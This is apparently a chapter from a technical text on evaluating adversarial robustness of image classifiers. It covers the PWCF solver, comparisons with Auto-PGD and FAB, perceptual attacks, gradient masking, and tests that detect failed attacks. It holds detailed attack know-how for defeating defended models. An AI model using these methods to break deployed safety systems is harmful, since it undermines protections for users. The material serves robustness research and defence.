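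Many general solvers need functions without kinks, which makes them unsuitable for most attacks. The ℓ∞ distance has a kink wherever the largest change passes from one colour value to another, and many networks also have kinks. In *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization* (2016), Curtis, Mitchell and Overton presented GRANSO, a solver they developed mainly for designing controllers for dynamical systems. It can handle kinks because it needs a gradient only almost everywhere. However, its users had to derive every gradient by hand, which is impractical for a deep network. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2021) introduced PyGRANSO, a version that computes the gradients automatically and can run on graphics cards.

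### How PyGRANSO chooses a step

The solver accepts problems of the form

minimise F(x) subject to cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i

In a minimum-norm attack, F is the distance, and one of the constraints requires the true class's lead s to be at most zero. In a fixed-budget attack, F is the loss with its sign reversed, and the constraints enforce the budget. The solver combines everything into a penalty function:

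φ(x) = μ · F(x) + Σᵢ max(cᵢ(x), 0)

The sum is the total violation of the constraints, and μ sets how much the objective counts against it. To find a direction d from the current point, the solver minimises a simplified version of φ:

μ · ∇F(x)·d + Σᵢ max(cᵢ(x) + ∇cᵢ(x)·d, 0) + ½ dᵀHd

The first two terms are linear approximations of the objective and the constraints, and the matrix H adds curvature. Exact second derivatives would take too much computation, so the solver estimates H from how the gradient has changed over earlier steps. This makes it a quasi-Newton method. Solving a series of such subproblems is known as sequential quadratic programming.

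If μ is too large, the search can converge to a point that violates the constraints. The solver therefore predicts how much each proposed step would reduce the violation. If the predicted reduction is too small, the solver computes the step it would take with μ = 0, when only the constraints count, and lowers μ until the proposed step's predicted reduction is a reasonable share of what the μ = 0 step would achieve.

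In the two-input example with squared ℓ2 distance, only the distance r from the clean point matters, so F = r² and the constraint is 1 − 5r ≤ 0. Suppose the search has reached the true radius, r = 0.20, with μ = 25 and H = 1. Moving back towards the clean point lowers the objective term at a rate of 25 × 0.4 = 10 and raises the violation at a rate of 5, so the proposed step goes backwards and breaks the constraint. With μ = 0, the best step is not to move, so the solver lowers μ. If it halves μ to 12.5, both rates are 5 and the search stays at r = 0.20. This value of μ corresponds to the threshold c = 1/12.5 = 0.08 in the previous section's penalty method, but the solver reaches it without restarting the search.

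The solver then uses a line search to decide how far to move. It tries a step length and accepts it only if φ falls by enough for a step of that length and the slope has flattened or reversed enough. This would fix the PGD run that kept jumping over the adversarial examples between 0.40 and 0.45. The line search would reject the step of 0.05 from 0.45, because it raises the score, and try a shorter one.

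### When the solver stops

The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so a solver can stop when the gradient is small. This test doesn't work for functions with kinks. For example, |x| has its minimum at 0, but its slope is −1 or +1 at every other point, however close. GRANSO keeps the gradients from recent nearby points and checks whether some weighted average of them is close to zero, as it can be for −1 and +1. For constrained problems, it uses the gradients of the whole penalty function. If the average is close to zero, the search is probably near a stationary point, where no small permitted step improves the objective to first order.

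PyGRANSO reports success only if this stationarity measure and the total constraint violation are both below user-set limits. Otherwise, the run ends when it reaches the iteration limit or the line search fails, and the two values show how far it was from meeting those limits. Auto-PGD and FAB give no such measure.

Curtis and Overton (2009), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm for Nonconvex, Nonsmooth Constrained Optimization*, proved that a method related to GRANSO converges to stationary points with probability one. It computes new gradients at many random points around each position, and the number needed grows with the number of variables. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables. GRANSO avoids this extra computation by reusing old gradients. Curtis and colleagues claim no convergence guarantee for GRANSO and instead support it with its performance on 200 controller-design problems.

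Even a perfect stationarity test would not show that the search had found the best answer. In a discussion of adversarial training, Liang and colleagues themselves give the example of maximising max(x, 0)² for x between −1 and 1. The maximum is 1, at x = 1, but every point from −1 to 0 is also stationary, with a value of 0. Half of the allowed range therefore passes the test with the worst possible value.

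### Adapting the solver to images

Used directly, PyGRANSO was slow on attacks and often returned poor solutions. Liang and colleagues call their modified version PWCF, for "PyGRANSO With Constraint-Folding". Its main change deals with the number of constraints. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has to stay between 0 and 1, and an ℓ∞ budget adds a second pair of limits for each, making 12,288 inequalities in all. Constraint folding merges a whole group of them into one:

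‖max(c(x), 0)‖₂ ≤ 0

Here c(x) is the list of constraint values in the group. In the two-input example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, neither input may fall below 0.35. The inputs at the point (0.32, 0.31) fall below this limit by 0.03 and 0.04, so the folded violation is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The folded constraint holds only if every original constraint holds. Folding adds a kink at the edge of the allowed region, which would cause problems for many solvers but not this one.

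Folding works for the ℓ∞ distance only after the problem is reformulated. The gradient of the ℓ∞ distance involves only the value that has changed most, so a solver that uses this distance directly may correct just a few values per step. PWCF replaces the distance with a separate limit on each value and folds these limits. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, compared three ways of writing the constraint on one CIFAR-10 image. Only the reformulated and folded version finished within ten minutes.

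For minimum-norm attacks under ℓ∞, PWCF introduces an extra variable t and solves

minimise t subject to |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ t for every i, with a changed label and a valid image

Under ℓ1, each input value gets its own tᵢ, and the solver minimises the sum of the tᵢ. The new ℓ1 form gave a smaller radius than the original on 17 of 18 CIFAR-10 images.

The ℓ∞ form also needed rescaling. A typical t is about 0.01 to 0.1, while the folded violation sums thousands of values and can be far larger, so the solver mainly reduced the violation and hardly reduced t. Minimising t·√n instead, where n is the number of input values, multiplies the objective by about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. In one run without rescaling, the line search failed after about 25 iterations and ended with a much larger radius.

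Fixed-budget attacks had the opposite problem. The loss can keep rising outside the budget, and the solver kept increasing it there instead of returning to the allowed region. PWCF therefore caps the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive value already means success. It caps cross-entropy at the logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 2.3 for ten classes. Above that value, the true class has a probability below 1/10, so some other class must have a higher one.

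PWCF runs in two stages. In the fixed-budget comparisons below, it tried ten random starts for 40 iterations each. It then continued only the run with the best result that satisfied the constraints, or the one with the smallest violation if none did. This second stage lasted up to 400 iterations. Minimum-norm searches ran for up to 4,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet-100.

### Results at a fixed budget

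Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with Auto-PGD on public, adversarially trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they used a separate network for each distance, trained against attacks under that distance. For ImageNet-100, they used one network trained against perceptual attacks (explained later in this section). The paper does not give the number of images behind these figures. In the Auto-PGD column, an image counts as robust only if attacks with cross-entropy and with the margin loss both failed.

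| Dataset and budget | No attack | Auto-PGD, both losses | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin loss | PWCF, both losses | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 73.29% | 0.00% | 17.93% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.61% | 80.92% | 81.99% | 81.02% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 90.81% | 67.33% | 88.71% | 68.20% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 75.04% | 40.86% | 42.50% | 43.52% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
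| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 75.04% | 45.20% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

With both losses, PWCF did slightly better than Auto-PGD under ℓ2 and worse under ℓ∞. Adding PWCF to Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.40 percentage points, except under ℓ1, where accuracy was already zero. The two attacks therefore missed different images, but running only Auto-PGD would have given almost the same numbers.

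PWCF with cross-entropy loss nearly failed under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 it left 88.71% of images correctly classified, only about two percentage points below the accuracy without an attack. Auto-PGD with the same loss left 69.44%, so the problem was the attack, not the network's gradients. Liang and colleagues argue that the cause is scaling. The gradient of cross-entropy grows as the loss rises, while the constraint violation does not, which they say makes the two hard to balance.

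The 2022 version complicates this explanation. On the same ℓ∞ test, Liang and colleagues reported 73.6% for PWCF with cross-entropy and 72.8% with the margin loss. They capped cross-entropy at 10 instead of 2.3 and kept image values between 0 and 1 by clipping them inside the classifier. The later set-up improved the margin-loss result by more than four points but made the cross-entropy result 15 points worse, even though a lower cap should have reduced the imbalance. The later paper does not explain the reversal. PWCF may need no tuning for each new image, but its results can depend heavily on how the user formulates the problem.

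In this form, PWCF was also about ten times slower than Auto-PGD on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet-100 images. Liang and colleagues suggest using it where reliability matters most, not for adversarial training.

### Radii compared with FAB

The minimum-norm comparison with FAB used the same small sets of images. Both networks had been trained against perceptual attacks. The table gives the radii each method found; smaller radii are better.

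| Dataset and distance | FAB, median | PWCF, median | FAB, mean | PWCF, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 10.50 | 7.29 | 13.92 | 12.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0245 | 0.0252 | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ1 | 400.6 | 390.6 | 435.4 | 408.1 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 6.81 | 6.88 | 6.75 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

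Liang and colleagues conclude that PWCF does better on average under ℓ1 and ℓ2 and about equally well under ℓ∞. The ℓ1 result is solid, since PWCF's radius on CIFAR-10 was smaller by 1.89 on average, with a standard error of about 0.56. The ℓ2 advantage was 0.019 with a standard error of about 0.027, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The two methods could differ a lot on individual images. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the ℓ2 difference was 0.25, a quarter of the average radius. Someone who needs the radius of a particular image should run both and keep the smaller result. This adds only modest running time, because PWCF was faster than FAB on average in every case except ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

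Liang and colleagues let the solver stop with a total constraint violation of up to 0.01, so the true class may still be ahead by a hundredth of a logit. The distance to the returned image would then be slightly too small to count as an upper bound on the radius. Running the classifier on that image shows whether this has happened.

The team had nothing to compare PWCF with for distances that FAB does not cover, so they checked it against itself. They computed radii under the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 distances for 60 CIFAR-10 images, then ran fixed-budget attacks at 0.8 and 1.2 times each radius. If both searches were perfect, robust accuracy would be 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger one.

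At the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 98.33% for ℓ1.5 and 93.33% for ℓ8, meaning that the attack succeeded on one and four of the 60 images. The radii for those images were at least 25% too large. At the larger budget, robust accuracy was 13% for ℓ1.5 and 1% for ℓ8, because the fixed-budget search missed some adversarial examples even though the minimum-norm search had already found one closer to the image. The team considers this reasonable quality, and most of the results agree, but a solver that misses about one in eight known adversarial examples will also miss unknown ones.

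### Attacks under a perceptual distance

The strongest results for PWCF come from a distance that PGD's usual projections cannot handle. A perceptual distance compares how a separate, already trained network responds to two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

In this formula, φ(x) is no longer the penalty function but the list of that network's internal values for image x. Two images with similar internal values should also look similar to people, even if many pixels differ. The images within a given perceptual distance form an irregular region, and no formula gives the nearest point in it, so PGD has no simple way to project.

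Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who proposed training against such attacks, had designed three methods that get around this. PPGD repeatedly approximates the distance with a linear function and projects onto that, while LPA and its faster variant, Fast-LPA, add the distance to the loss as a penalty. Liang and colleagues compared these methods with PWCF on the 5,000 images of the ImageNet-100 validation set, using Laidlaw's budget of 0.5. An attack counted as successful only if its image fooled the classifier and stayed within the budget.

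| Attack | Success, cross-entropy | Violations, cross-entropy | Success, margin loss | Violations, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 3.54% | 73.8% | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| PPGD | 25.5% | 5.44% | 38.5% | 0% |
| PWCF | 93.6% | 0.62% | 100% | 0% |

With the margin loss, PWCF succeeded on every image without breaking the budget. The team also used PWCF to estimate the perceptual radius of 85 of the images, and every radius was far below the budget of 0.5. An effective attack should therefore succeed on practically every image at this budget, but only PWCF did. An evaluator who relied on PPGD would have called more than 60% of the images robust.

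The same radii suggest that 0.5 is too large a budget for comparing classifiers, because this network's true robust accuracy is zero at that radius. They also show the advantage of a general solver like PWCF, which lets researchers try a new distance by specifying it, without first designing an attack for it.

### Whether the solver exposes gradient masking

Stationarity is a first-order property, so a defence that flattens the gradient should pass the test easily. The following argument comes from the definitions and the two-input example, not from an experiment.

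In the version of the classifier that rounds both inputs to one decimal place, the margin loss at the clean point (0.5, 0.5) is −1 and its gradient is zero. The point satisfies every constraint, and all the gradients available to the solver are zero, so the stationarity measure is zero too. PyGRANSO would stop at once and report success, although there are adversarial examples about 0.15 away, within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.16. PWCF's ten random starts would help only a little, because only about 1% of the allowed square is misclassified and all ten starts would miss it roughly nine times in ten.

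The final loss is negative, which means the attack did not fool the classifier. But a robust input would also give a negative loss, no constraint violation and a small stationarity measure. The only sign that the input may not be robust is that the run ended before leaving its starting point.

In the minimum-norm form, the wrong label is a constraint. The clean point violates it by 1, a hundred times the limit that Liang and colleagues set. The gradient of this constraint is zero, so no step is predicted to reduce the violation, even when μ is zero. The run ends at the iteration limit or when the line search fails, with the violation still at 1. The evaluator can see that the search failed, but that is true of any minimum-norm search that finds nothing, so the warning comes mostly from how the problem is posed. PyGRANSO also reports the size of the remaining violation.

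PyGRANSO's formal requirements do not rule out defences that flatten the gradient. A rounding step meets them because it has a gradient almost everywhere, even though that gradient is zero. Curtis and Overton's convergence proof excludes rounding because it assumes that the function's local steepness is bounded. But Goodfellow's ramped staircase satisfies that assumption and is still flat at most points. The proof guarantees only a stationary point, and any point on a flat step is stationary.

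Repairing the gradient with BPDA may not be enough either, because a line search checks each step against the real classifier. In the rounded example, BPDA's first step leaves the score unchanged, so a line search would reject it and any shorter step in the same direction. With randomised defences, the line search would compare values computed with different random choices, so it might accept or reject a step by chance.

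The solver's result can also pass both tests but give a radius that is far too large. In the previous section's one-input example, the gradient leads to the farther of two boundaries. PyGRANSO would accept the point found there because it satisfies the label constraint and no small step improves on it.

Liang and colleagues did not test PWCF on any defence known to have obfuscated gradients. Their attack comparisons used only adversarially trained networks, and their experiments did not include any of the three types of obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues identify. There appears to be no later published test of PWCF on such a defence either. Its good results on networks with useful gradients are therefore no evidence that it can break, or even detect, a defence that obfuscates them.

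### Radius or accuracy at one budget

Liang and colleagues argue that evaluators should report robustness radii instead of robust accuracy at a single budget, partly because the choice of budget is arbitrary. Like Risse and colleagues, they found no rigorous reason for the common values, and they point out that the usual justification would support many others equally well. The choice can also determine which classifier looks better. An ordinary network is usually more accurate than an adversarially trained one on clean images and less accurate under attack. Liang and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may partly reflect the choice of budgets, since each network does best at a different one.

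They also argue that robust accuracy at a fixed budget depends on the choice of attack. If the budget is larger than an image's radius, it can allow infinitely many adversarial examples, and different attacks find different kinds. They measured these differences with the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂, which is 1 if the attack changes a single value and √n if it changes all n values equally. On 500 ImageNet-100 images, the ratio depended on the distance, the loss and the solver, and PWCF's solutions varied more than Auto-PGD's. A fair measure of robust accuracy would have to cover every kind of adversarial example, which may be impossible. The smallest distance to an adversarial example doesn't depend on which of several equally close examples a search finds.

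This second argument is weaker than the first. A single adversarial example is enough to count an image as vulnerable, so having many within the budget makes a fixed-budget attack easier. Attacks' results should differ mainly on images whose radius is just below the budget, and on these networks the combined attacks gained at most 0.4 points over Auto-PGD. A measured radius also depends on the solver, and some of PWCF's ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 searches returned radii that were too large.

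Variety matters more for adversarial training, where a network may learn to resist only the kind of change it has seen. Liang and colleagues attacked two ImageNet-100 networks, one trained against ℓ2 attacks and one against perceptual attacks, using Auto-PGD with an ℓ1 budget of 1,200. Both fell to 0% accuracy, which the team took as evidence that perceptual training does not generalise better to ℓ1 attacks. But the median ℓ1 radius they found for the perceptually trained network was about 391, so the budget was about three times what was needed for half the images. At that budget, both networks could fail completely even if one were considerably more robust. Comparing their ℓ1 radii would have been a better test.

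Using radii still requires an arbitrary choice of distance metric. Radii are unnecessary when the problem sets the budget, for example when a system rejects any input that differs from a reference copy by more than a set amount. It is then enough to test whether an attack can succeed within that amount, which Auto-PGD does about ten times faster than PWCF. Most comparisons between classifiers have no such limit, so a whole robustness curve is more useful than one point on it.

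## Tests that tell a failed attack from a robust classifier

An attack can fail because the classifier resisted it or because the search was too weak. The solver can reach a stationary point either when the input is robust or when the gradient has been flattened, so reaching one does not show why the attack failed. Researchers have therefore designed tests of the attack itself.

### Five warning signs

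Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a gradient attack is working properly.

| Warning sign | Why a working attack would not produce it |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so it has probably got stuck at a local optimum |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
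| An attack with no distance limit succeeds on less than 100% of images | Inputs with other labels always exist somewhere |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | A directed search should find anything that 100,000 or so random draws can find |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one did, and more |

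The two-input classifier with its score multiplied by 1,000 shows four of the five signs. PGD with cross-entropy stays at (0.5, 0.5), so it fails even with no distance limit and does no better as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.15, 100,000 random draws would find about 116 adversarial examples, and an attack computed on the original classifier would also fool the scaled one. The first sign, a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, is missing because both attacks fail.

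A warning sign shows that the attack is failing, but masking is not always the cause. In the one-input example, PGD bounced between 0.40 and 0.45, while random draws would have found an adversarial example one time in ten. That was a warning sign, but the gradient was accurate everywhere and the step size caused the failure. The evaluator should respond by improving the attack, and only the improved attack can show how far the robust accuracy was overstated.

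The absence of a warning sign can be very weak evidence that a classifier is robust, especially when the test is random sampling. For example, if a linear classifier has a weight of 1 on each of 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, the worst change within a budget ε lowers the score by 3,072ε. In a random change, most of the individual effects cancel out, so the standard deviation of the change in score is only 32ε. The best of 100,000 draws usually lowers the score by about 4.3 standard deviations, or 138ε. Random sampling would therefore usually need a budget more than 20 times the robustness radius to find an adversarial example.

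### A defence that passes the list

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers still began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a randomised defence did not rely on masking.

Their counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs each time the network runs. During adversarial training, the network learns how much noise to add. PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

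Popovic and colleagues trained several versions on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Where the noise goes | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Weights, one noise level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
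| Weights, one per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Layer outputs, one per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Layer outputs, one per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

Under ordinary PGD, noise appeared to add 4 to 12 points of robust accuracy. With EOT, the noisy networks were 3 to 8 points worse than the one without noise. This reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, and the tests included a second architecture and a smaller budget. The result is less clear for one-step attacks, where 7 of the 16 kept slightly higher accuracy than their noiseless counterparts even with EOT.

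Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report that PNI passes the five checks and did not repeat them on their own networks. But a noisy network could pass them even if the noise weakens the attack. Suppose noise gives a gradient entry the wrong sign 38% of the time, as in the earlier EOT example. PGD then moves the corresponding input in the right direction 62% of the time and makes about a quarter of its normal progress. This iterative attack can still beat a single-step attack, succeed more often with a larger budget and eventually reach 100% success with no limit on the budget. But it is slower, so a run of ten steps misses adversarial examples that it would find without the noise.

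The five signs detect attacks that have stopped working but can miss attacks that a defence has only weakened. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, though they concede it could still miss some masking.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues propose six automated measurements in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), each with a suggested fix.

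| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the input is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 differs from the original by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but ended on a point that is not one | Return the best point found |
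| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps supplied at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no distance limit | Change the loss |

The fourth indicator uses the best loss so far, so temporary drops in the loss do not affect it. If the best margin loss has risen from −1.0 to 0.4 by step 90 and to 0.5 by step 100, the last ten steps contributed 0.1 of a total gain of 1.5, or about 7%. The attack was still improving and should have run for longer.

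Before the full attack, the evaluator runs the first two checks on ten random images, because bad gradients would make the full attack pointless. The evaluator then runs the attack, checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images after each fix. If the attack still fails and none of these problems is found, the evaluator tries it with no distance limit, again on ten images.

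Silent success turned out to be a common programming error, present in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). AutoAttack had a related fault. It returned the original image whenever the attack failed, which spoils a transfer test because a changed image that does not fool the first model might still fool the second.

The one-input example shows why the last indicator is useful. PGD's best loss stops improving after the first step, so the check for incomplete optimisation detects no problem. But PGD still alternates between 0.40 and 0.45 with no distance limit, so the unconstrained check detects the failure. It also works on the classifier with a fine ripple in its score, from the discussion of single-step training. That classifier's gradient is neither zero nor noisy enough to trigger the first two indicators, but unlimited PGD with steps of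 0.05 climbs to (0.75, 0.75), then alternates between that point and (0.70, 0.70) without ever changing the label.

Pintor and colleagues applied their procedure to seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed, using 100 images for each. They also ran Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and DLR loss. The table gives robust accuracy and, for Auto-PGD, shows the lower of the two results.

| Defence | What the fixes changed | Original attack | Auto-PGD | After fixes |
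|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Used logits instead of softmax | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Averaged over nearby points, kept the best point, ran longer | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | The same three changes | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Ran 100 steps instead of 10 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | Doubled the steps and normalised the gradient | 77% | 3% | 1% |
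| JPEG compression | Used BPDA and a loss that rewards confident errors | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Ran longer and avoided the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 3% |

The fixes lowered robust accuracy by 32 to 94 percentage points. But on four of the seven defences, Auto-PGD did about as well without any diagnosis. The fixes made the most difference where Auto-PGD did not repair the gradient, as with JPEG compression, random transformations and k-winners-take-all. The fixed attack on k-winners-take-all still triggered two indicators of attack failure, so the measured robust accuracy of 9% is probably too high.

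PGD attacks on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one served as a check for false alarms. Neither attack triggered any indicator. Robust accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 48% for the adversarially trained one.

Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on six published robust classifiers. With no distance limit, the attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five classifiers, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, but this may go too far. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports that PGD without projection reduced accuracy to 0% on one of the six, the defence trained with extra unlabelled data. Auto-PGD with no distance limit had failed on three or four of the ten images for that defence, depending on the loss.

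Auto-PGD may fail with no distance limit because it starts with steps of twice the budget, which can push most pixels straight to 0 or 1, where the gradient may be useless. The same attack could still work well at a budget of 8/255. Failure without a limit proves that the unlimited run was faulty, but the evaluator still has to check whether the fault also affects the budget of interest.

If none of the six indicators is triggered, the evaluator can rule out the failures they detect. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot prove that a program has none.

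### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. For each test image, they build a slightly altered classifier:

1. Choose random "inner" points well within the budget ε around the clean image, and random "boundary" points at a distance of exactly ε.
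2. Run these points and the clean image through every layer of the defended network except the last, and record the resulting values, called features.
3. Train a new linear last layer with two classes, one for the clean image and the inner points and one for the boundary points. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the clean image, and record whether it changes the label within the budget.

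Every boundary point is now an adversarial example, so the attack should succeed on every image. The test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to see how easy the problem is.

All the layers before the last stay unchanged, so any rounding, noise or flat regions in them still hinder the attack. The team also rescales the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original logits. Otherwise the test could hide the kind of numerical failure that defensive distillation causes.

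The classifier that rounds its two inputs to one decimal place illustrates the method. Suppose the evaluator uses a budget of 0.16 and plants an adversarial example at (0.34, 0.34), which rounds to (0.3, 0.3). Inner points within 0.08 of (0.5, 0.5) round to values between 0.4 and 0.6. A new last layer with the score a + b − 0.7 separates these points from the planted example. Ordinary PGD gets a zero gradient, so it stays at (0.5, 0.5) and fails the test. PGD with BPDA lowers both inputs to 0.34 and passes.

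Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 peer-reviewed defences, all evaluated under ℓ∞ budgets. The original attacks on 11 of them failed the test. Stronger attacks have since broken all 13, so these failures correctly indicated weak evaluations.

For two of the 11, the test led the team to break a defence that nobody had broken before. For one of these defences, the original attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. The attack's code had let the network's batch normalisation statistics change while the attack ran. After the team fixed this and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

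The other was a detector of adversarial examples, and detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples must escape detection. But the detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial problem, so an attack that doesn't account for it could still pass. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector flags, and the attack must find one. The original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that also imitated the features of a normal image scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

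A failed test shows that the attack misses adversarial examples that certainly exist, so its failure to break the real defence is poor evidence of robustness. The failed test does not show that the defence is weak, however. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to an error in a proof, which removes the reason to believe a theorem without showing that the theorem is false. They argue that critics should be able to reject an evaluation on these grounds without first breaking the defence.

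An attack can fail the test and still break a defence. The improved attacks on four of the 13 defences greatly lowered robust accuracy but scored below 0.95, so stronger attacks may exist.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, and two flawed evaluations did pass. In one, the attack itself worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label. On images the network already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this error because the altered classifier labels every clean image correctly. In the other, which evaluated a defence called feature scattering, random sampling found a planted example on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

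### Whether planted examples are as hard to find as real ones

The second case illustrates a general objection to the test, which is that the examples the evaluator plants may be easier or harder for the attack to find than real ones. More boundary points make the test easier, and more inner points make it harder. The test is also harder if the new decision boundary lies close to the planted points, because only a small region around them then has the wrong label, and even an attack that works well on the real defence may miss it.

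Zimmermann and colleagues measured this effect on one defence with three attacks. The defence's robust accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As they moved the decision boundary towards the planted points, the test scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0. At an easy enough setting, the test would have distinguished the three attacks less clearly.

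The team recommends starting with the hardest version of the test, making it easier until the attack succeeds on nearly every image, and then comparing the attack with random sampling at that difficulty. The attack fails the test if no setting gives a nearly perfect score or if random points do about as well. Because evaluators can lower the difficulty until their own attack succeeds, the test depends largely on the comparison with random sampling. The linear example with 3,072 inputs showed that beating random sampling is not difficult for a gradient attack in high dimensions.

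The altered classifier also has only two classes, so an attack that uses the DLR loss, which needs at least three, cannot run on it unchanged. If the evaluator substitutes the margin loss, the test no longer covers the exact attack used on the real defence. The test also misses problems that arise when several wrong classes compete. A pass therefore shows that the attack can optimise through the network's earlier layers to find some adversarial examples, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good evaluation.

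The test also needs to be redesigned for classifiers without an ordinary last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues advise designers of unusual defences to build their own versions. Later researchers applied the test to an image defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere and developed a counterpart for text, both covered in later sections.

### Gradient-free and transfer attacks as cross-checks

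An attack that does not use the defence's gradient gives an independent check on one that does. If it finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack was too weak. RobustBench makes this comparison automatically and flags a network if Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than the gradient attacks do.

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, is another common choice. It estimates a slope from values of the loss alone. At each step, it draws a list Δ of random +1s and −1s, one for each input value, and computes

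ĝ = [ L(x + hΔ, y) − L(x − hΔ, y) ] / (2h) · Δ

The number h sets how far apart the two test points are. SPSA averages its gradient estimate over many random lists and then takes a step as PGD would.

The rippled classifier shows how this can help. Its exact gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (−7, −6), which points the wrong way. Without the ripple, the gradient would be (3, 4). With h = 0.05, averaging the estimates from Δ = (1, 1) and Δ = (1, −1) gives about (3.05, 4.05), because the two test points are far enough apart that the ripple hardly matters. With h = 0.001, the estimate is about (−5.4, −4.4), and SPSA moves in the wrong direction, as PGD does.

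Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found a case where white-box attacks gave robust accuracy figures that were too high. They compared neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, and used SPSA to check their PGD results for masking. SPSA was the weaker attack on most models, but it left Laplacian random-feature classifiers with substantially lower robust accuracy than the white-box attacks did.

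These classifiers approximate a kernel machine with waves of random frequencies, some of them extremely high. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to these extreme frequencies, which they expect to make the local gradient uninformative. Similar classifiers with a Gaussian kernel have fewer extreme frequencies, and PGD recovered over several steps against them.

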